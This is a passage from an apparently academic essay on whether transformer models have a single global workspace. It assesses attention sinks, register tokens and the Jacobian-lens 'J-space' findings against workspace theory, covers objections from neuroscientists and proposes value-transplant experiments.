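| Candidate | Many positions can write to it | Entry is selective | Many positions can read it | Content varies and readers use it |
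|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token sink, causal language model | Failed: it can attend only to itself | Failed: its attention weight is always one | Met: every later position can attend to it | Failed: after a fixed marker, its vector is the same for every text |
| Delimiter sink, causal language model | Partial: earlier positions can, but in Llama 2 7B its early heads attend mostly to itself | Untested: its attention in later layers might follow the text or ignore it | Met: every later position can attend to it | Untested: probes find some information, which doesn't show use |
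| No-op register, vision transformer | Met: it can attend to every patch | Untested: studies measure the attention it receives, not how it spreads its own | Met: every patch can attend to it | Failed: its value vector is too short to convey much |
| Constant-broadcast sink, vision transformer | Met: it can attend to every patch | Untested: same gap as for no-op registers | Met: every patch can attend to it | Failed: a value from another image works almost as well |
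| [CLS] or register that carries content | Met: it starts the same for every image and gains image information | Partial: [CLS] favours different patches in different images, but many are outliers | Met: every patch can attend to it | Partial: probes decode the content and [CLS] seems to read registers, but no value swap confirms use |

No candidate meets all four conditions. Most of the "met" entries follow from the attention mask, so they show only what is possible. For example, a patch that can send information to a register may never do so. The last row has better support because probes show that its tokens do take in information about the image.

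One token can have more than one of the roles in these rows. Each head computes its own value vector, so a register could send almost nothing through one head and a good deal through another. The no-op row also relies on the length of the value vector, which was an unreliable guide in the robot controller, where a sink with a short value vector still affected the planned actions. But swapping in that sink's value from another situation changed almost nothing, so the sink would still fail the fourth test.

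The results apply to standard models. But when *BOS Summary* let the first position attend to the whole prompt, that position met the first condition and its vector came to identify the input.

### An argument for one workspace

The concentration of attention on a few positions suggests an argument for workspace unity:

1. If all positions exchange selected content through one position, they share one workspace.
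2. Attention sinks are such positions.
3. So a transformer has one workspace.

This is a reconstruction, but descriptions of sinks as "global", or as places that aggregate information, invite it.

The table is strong evidence against the claim that sinks are such positions. The most common kind, the first-token sink, fails three of the four tests, and a delimiter sink can connect only earlier tokens to later ones. [CLS] and register tokens come closest, but the evidence that other positions use the information they hold is incomplete.

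A position could pass all four tests and still carry little of the information that moves between positions, because positions in a transformer can also attend to one another directly. He and Wu built a model that shows how this kind of direct access can leave a workspace unused. It has several modules, a competition for entry to the workspace and a broadcast to every module, but one module can read all the facts. Two trained versions answered every test question. When the researchers replaced the broadcast with one from another input, none of 2,048 outputs changed, because the module that reads all the facts could answer without messages from the others. Similarly, a late position in a language model can attend to every earlier token without going through a hub.

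### Three noticeboards

The conditional premise, that exchange through one position makes one workspace, sounds almost true by definition. Three imaginary offices show what it leaves out.

In a causal transformer, all later positions can read the beginning-of-sequence token, but none can add information to it. Sharing this token therefore doesn't make the positions one workspace, because that would require them to exchange content. An attention map shows only which positions are read, so a token that passes content between positions can look the same as one that doesn't.

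Another office has two boards, one read by the east staff and the other by the west staff. A note on the east board reaches the west staff only if somebody copies it to the west board. If nobody copies notes between the boards, the office has two workspaces.

Sinks that differ from head to head, as in DINOv2, can easily form a single workspace because every head operates at every position. If one head reads from sink A and another from sink B, the same position receives both contributions. The model combines them in that position's residual stream, where the next layer can use them together.

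Two sinks have different readers only if some positions attend to one and not the other. The causal mask guarantees this for positions between two delimiter sinks, which can attend only to the earlier one. The groups of tagged tokens that Zhang and colleagues found in Phi-3 Medium also meet this condition. Even so, a token after both sinks can attend to both and pass information from them to every later token.

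In the last office, workers take down the board at noon and put up a new one. The morning's notes remain available only if somebody copies them over. At every moment all the staff exchange notes through one board, yet the morning and afternoon boards may share no content. The premise therefore needs an amendment. Exchange through one position makes one workspace only if the position stays the same or its contents are carried over to the position that replaces it.

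Sinks can change across layers. In vision transformers the main sink is [CLS] in the early layers and a patch in deeper ones, and in DeepSeek-14B some sinks form only at layer 22. The new sink could inherit content from the old one, because it read from the old one in earlier layers. For example, if [CLS] sends a fact about the image to every patch in layer 5 and one of those patches becomes the sink in layer 20, that patch may still hold the fact in its residual stream. However, becoming a sink tends to obscure such content, as it does in DeepSeek-14B. To test whether the late sink in a given model inherits content, one could change the early sink's value vector and check whether the late sink's value vector changes too.

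Although the argument fails, a transformer might still have a single workspace that doesn't depend on hub positions. It might also have several workspaces, or none. Showing that it has several would require finding two groups of readers, each able to use content that doesn't reach the other. The experiments on sinks haven't tested for this.

### A shared format in place of a shared location

The main proposal for a workspace without a central position comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. They looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words, wherever in the text those representations occur. Most of their experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

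Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates what a vector in the middle of the network disposes the model to say. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, and here it records how a small change to the vector at one position would alter the final vectors at that position and all later ones. The researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix for each layer:

J = average of ∂(final vector at position *t′*) / ∂(vector at position *t* in this layer), for *t′* ≥ *t*

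Multiplying a vector by J maps it into the last layer's representation space. The model's output matrix then turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words.

The averaging separates effects that hold across texts from those specific to one text. If a direction raises the score of "France" by 3 in one text and lowers it by 3 in another, its average effect is zero. A direction that raises the score by 1 in both has an average effect of 1, so the lens identifies it as the direction for "France".

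Each vocabulary token has one such direction per layer. The J-space is the set of vectors formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It is a format, and a vector at any position can have a component in it.

Gurnee and colleagues tested for five properties that they associate with conscious access in the functional sense. A typical experiment replaces one word's direction in the vectors with another word's.

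| Property | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | Ask the model to think of a sport, then swap "Soccer" for "Rugby" | It names rugby |
| Directed control | Tell it to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copies a sentence about a painting | "Orange" tops the lens readout |
| Internal reasoning | Ask for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, then swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
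| Flexible use | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about capital, language and continent | All the answers become China's |
| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage | It calls the passage French but continues it in Spanish |

These examples are the clearest cases. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider, the swap produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In the test of flexible use, which covered sixteen kinds of question, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when its strength was doubled. It failed most often when the original word was only weakly present in the J-space.

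The researchers also derived a vector for a concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder. Most of what the model represents about a concept is therefore not in the form it uses for its reports, which suggests something close to selection.

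The J-space behaves this way only in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Lens readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers mainly give the next word of the output. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack J-space content or the lens fails to detect it.

The researchers acknowledge several other gaps. The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. It lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them, and some of its lists make no sense to readers. The researchers can't yet predict which tasks will require the J-space, and they haven't found the mechanism by which content enters it. They also haven't shown that the rest of the network divides into separate specialised modules, which global workspace theory assumes.

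### How J-space content moves between positions

The paper's main text examines transfer between positions, though it doesn't discuss attention sinks. For each attention head, the researchers tested how strongly the head's value and output matrices transmit the J-space directions, and whether a direction still stands for the same word afterwards. They called the 1 per cent of heads in the workspace layers that did best on both measures "broadcast heads".

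They then switched these heads off. In the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the top 25 words in the J-space stayed there, compared with 86 per cent when they switched off the same number of random heads. The model's next-word prediction changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads. Switching these heads off therefore disturbed the J-space much more than it disturbed next-word prediction.

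The effect was largest in a task that depends on carrying content from one part of a conversation to another. The researchers injected a concept into the vectors of the user's message only, and later asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. It named the concept in 54 per cent of trials normally and in 9 per cent with the broadcast heads turned off. The injection and the report happen at different positions, so this task can show that content moved between them, unlike most of the paper's swaps, which apply to every position at once.

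The measures used to identify broadcast heads capture what a head would transmit from a position if it attended there, not where it attends, so they don't show what route the content took. The heads could move content directly between many pairs of ordinary positions, or route much of it through a few delimiters. Examining their attention maps, then swapping values at any position that stood out, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

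The first-token sink is the only candidate that the architecture excludes. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports that the standard recipe for fitting the lens omits the first 16 positions of every text. The averages behind the lens therefore leave out the most common sink, although one can still apply the finished lens to it.

A first-token sink might still help this kind of workspace. A broadcast head has nothing to relay at most positions, and a sink would let it do nothing there. Attention maps could show whether broadcast heads do attend to the sink at those positions.

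Wang and Reid fitted the lens to Mamba models. The running state in these models is closer to a central noticeboard than anything in a standard transformer, because later positions can't look up earlier ones individually. They could read known intermediate concepts from both the residual stream at a position and the running state. Combining the two recovered more of these concepts than the residual stream alone on at least five of six kinds of task in every Mamba model they tried.

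Changing those concepts worked less well. In questions with an intermediate step, the edits often made the model output the inserted concept itself. For example, a model asked for the number of legs might answer "ant". The inserted concept has then reached the output, but no later process has combined it with knowledge about ants. The models had at most 2.8 billion parameters and differed from Claude in training as well as design, so the contrast with Claude may have little to do with the running state. The result does show that reading a concept in this format is weaker evidence of a workspace than redirecting reasoning with it.

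### Objections from two workspace theorists

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache assess the J-space against the neuronal version of the theory, which they helped to develop. They call the finding a landmark and accept that the J-space makes selected information globally available, but they have reservations about how closely it matches the workspace in the brain.

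They first objected that the paper didn't demonstrate ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of content into the workspace. They proposed presenting a stimulus at gradually increasing strength to see whether the J-space switches on abruptly while earlier layers respond in proportion. Gurnee and colleagues later ran a similar experiment, replacing a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' starting vectors and varying the proportions. In early layers, the vector at that position changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

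This looks like ignition, with two qualifications. First, the sharp switch appears in the whole vector, though somewhat sooner in the J-space part, so it isn't specific to the J-space. Second, the two countries compete for one position, whereas in global workspace theory content from different processes competes for the attention of the entire system. That would correspond more closely to competition between positions.

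Another concern was capacity, because about 25 J-space directions are active at once, whereas most estimates of human working memory are around three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that several words often describe a single idea, and a later experiment supports this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were present once it had read the first few, including those it hadn't reached yet, which looks like one idea, "animals", spread over many words.

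They also point out that the J-space has no units of its own but shares its neurons with everything else the model represents, whereas the theory predicts workspace neurons with long-distance connections. They consider this difference important for neuroscience but largely irrelevant to whether a machine can have a workspace. It does matter for the search for hubs, though, because if the workspace needs no dedicated units, there is even less reason to expect it to need a dedicated position.

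They think the most fundamental objection is that a transformer lacks the recurrent loops that sustain activity in the brain's workspace. Information moves through the layers once, and the network is then idle until it receives more input. They allow that successive layers may imitate successive moments, and that a model that reads its own output has a kind of loop. At their suggestion, the Anthropic team tested whether the J-space helps to bridge a delay. The team gave the model sequences in which the first word determined the last, with distracting words in between. In preliminary results, removing J-space content impaired prediction of the last word across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

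The commentary grew out of an exchange with the Anthropic researchers, and it is an interpretation of their experiments, not an independent repetition.

### Does one format make one workspace?

When two people talk to the same model at the same time, their conversations share a format, because both use the same weights and therefore the same J-space directions. But each conversation has its own content, and nothing one person types reaches the other. Workspace unity requires shared content, so a common format can't be enough. Chandaria and colleagues describe a similar choice in Chalmers's work on how many subjects one AI system supports, where the candidates include the model itself and a thread tied to one conversation.

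Within a conversation, the J-space has different contents at different positions. Gurnee and colleagues describe a "per-token-position workspace". In their experiment with lists of unrelated words, only the most recent few words stayed in the J-space as the list went on. A model that reads 1,000 tokens therefore produces 1,000 sets of contents in each layer, all in the same format.

If each position is a separate workspace, 1,000 positions make 1,000 workspaces that exchange some of their contents. If positions are like successive moments, there is one workspace whose contents change. Gurnee and colleagues favour the comparison with time. They describe layers and positions as two dimensions along which processing unfolds, and note that attention gives each position access to everything that earlier layers computed earlier in the conversation.

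The comparison suits a model with a causal mask. Such a model generates text one position at a time. It processes a prompt in parallel, but the mask makes the vectors the same as if it had read the tokens one by one. Position 10 can't use what position 500 holds, just as a person on Monday can't use what they will learn on Tuesday, and we don't conclude from this that the person has two workspaces. On this reading, a language model could have a single workspace without a hub. Gurnee and colleagues don't go that far, and two features of transformers limit the conclusion.

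One is depth. In one of their examples, the model computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate result 21 becomes the top word in the J-space at about layer 71, and 42 follows roughly eight layers later. A process in layer 40 can't read either number, at that position or any later one, because attention in layer 40 uses only what earlier layers have computed. Either one can reach layer 40 only if the model writes it out and then reads it back as a token. So content in the J-space is available to many later processes but never to all of them.

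Second, not every transformer has an order in time. In a vision transformer, all patches attend to one another and change together. It has no single present moment, so differences between patches can't count as changes in one workspace over time. The J-space experiments concern language models, and the lens as defined there needs a vocabulary of output words.

The evidence for flexible use also leaves open whether there is one workspace, because the researchers replaced "France" with "China" at every position. The result shows that many processes can read the format, but not that positions would agree on the content without the intervention. A stricter experiment would put "China" at half of the positions and "Japan" at the other half, then ask for the country's capital and language. Consistent answers would suggest that the positions come to share the same content. If the model gave Beijing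 as the capital and Japanese as the language, its processes would be drawing on separate contents. Dehaene and Naccache wonder whether a suitably divided model could host two J-spaces that sometimes disagree, like the two hemispheres of a split-brain patient.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that language models mix little information between positions in the middle layers. This appears to conflict with the fact that the J-space is active in those layers, with its broadcast heads concentrated in the first half of its range. If little information moves between positions there, it is hard to see how these layers could contain a workspace that spans positions.

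Both claims can be true if a few heads move most of the information between positions. Suppose the middle layers have 1,000 heads, of which 990 give 95 per cent of their attention to a sink and 10 give it none. The sink still receives 94 per cent on average, and a measure of average mixing would be close to zero. The ten active heads could still relay selected content throughout the text. The J-space also never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in the model's vectors, so statistics about the vectors as a whole could easily miss it. A workspace that admits only selected content might even benefit if there is little mixing elsewhere. But the two groups studied different models with different measures, and it is uncertain whether the middle layers mix little. Measuring sinks and J-space transfer in the same heads of one model would test this explanation.

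### A transplant test for sinks

The tests for a hub leave the most doubt about whether readers use what a position holds. He and Wu offer a stricter check in a sequence of four tests, which includes their transplant of a message between inputs, described earlier with the football example.

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model need the channel? | Set every broadcast to zero | Accuracy fell by 69 to 78 points on questions that need both modules, and by at most 2.3 on the others |
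| Does the receiver use the content? | Transplant one message from another input | 97 per cent of outputs were the predicted combined answer, against 0.4 per cent without the transplant |
| How does the content act? | Keep the transplant but restore the receiver's original queries | The original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases |
| Does one message serve several receivers? | Send it to three receivers that know different things | All three gave their own combined answer in 84 per cent of cases, against 3 per cent without the transplant |

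The third result is that the message changes what the receiver looks up in its own memory, so that it retrieves Bill's location instead of Jeff's. Giving the receiver the queries that the transplant had produced, without the transplant itself, reproduced the new output in 2,047 cases. The fourth result comes from two separate models built with three receivers.

Training helps determine whether a receiver relays an answer or combines the message with its own knowledge, so the architecture alone doesn't show which it does. In four models, He and Wu scrambled the receiver's own records in a quarter of the training examples that needed both modules. Although the records were reliable the rest of the time, each model learned to work out the answer in the sending module and only relay it through the receiver, and did so in at least 428 of 512 cases.

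These models have only 6.9 million parameters and cover only a small set of people, places and objects. He and Wu also trained two models with a second route between the modules, to test the method when information has other routes, as it does in an ordinary transformer. Zeroing the workspace reduced correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512, so these models barely needed it. A transplanted message still moved 76 and 134 outputs to the combined answer, while random changes of the same size moved 3 and 2. A transplant can therefore detect that readers use a position's content even when they could manage without it.

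They also tried the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model. The model first answers a question with the name of an object's owner, and a later message supplies a table of names and locker codes. The researchers replaced the name's representation with one from another conversation and asked for the owner's code. The predicted combined answer appeared in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12. The carrier in this experiment is an ordinary name in a place the researchers chose, which is easier to work with than a suspected hub position.

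Researchers could use the same approach on a delimiter sink. Suppose a model's input is "Jeff has the football. Jeff is in the room. Bill is in the hospital." and the last full stop is a sink. In the donor text, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. Researchers would replace the full stop's value vectors with those from the donor, leave the attention on it unchanged, and prompt the model for the football's location. If the model outputs "room", the sink's contents did not affect the answer. "Kitchen" would mean that the sink passed on a finished answer, and "hospital" would mean that later positions took Bill's name from the sink and looked up his location in the text.

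The sink has to come after all the facts. A full stop directly after the first sentence couldn't carry information about where anybody is, so it could never supply the answer "kitchen", and the test couldn't detect relaying. An answer of "room" would also need a follow-up, because the question can attend directly to the words "Jeff has the football". Blocking that route would show whether the model can use the sink when it has to. The test is pointless for a first token that is always the same marker, because the transplant would replace its vector with an exact copy.

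Testing registers requires a different task. If a register from a picture of a cat is inserted while the model is processing a picture of a dog, the model may label the picture a cat, but that would happen whether the register relayed a finished label or supplied evidence for other positions to combine. The task must depend on one fact from the register and another from the patches, and the model's answer must differ depending on which of these the register does.

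He and Wu name the representations that Gurnee and colleagues found as the natural next target for their method. Some of the J-space swaps already come close to such a test. When "ant" replaces "spider" in a question about leg count, a model that ignores the swap should answer 8, one that repeats the inserted word should answer "ant", and one that combines it with knowledge about ants should answer 6. Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the direction for "ant" already contains a trace of "6" by swapping the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which is consistent with the model still having to work out the answer from the concept.

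The test with several receivers could also help show whether two suspected hubs belong to one workspace. Researchers would transplant the same fact at each hub in turn and record at which later positions the answers changed. If both transplants affected the same positions in the same way, the hubs would be two access points to one workspace. If each affected only its own set of positions, that would be positive evidence for separate workspaces, which the failure of the unity argument doesn't provide.
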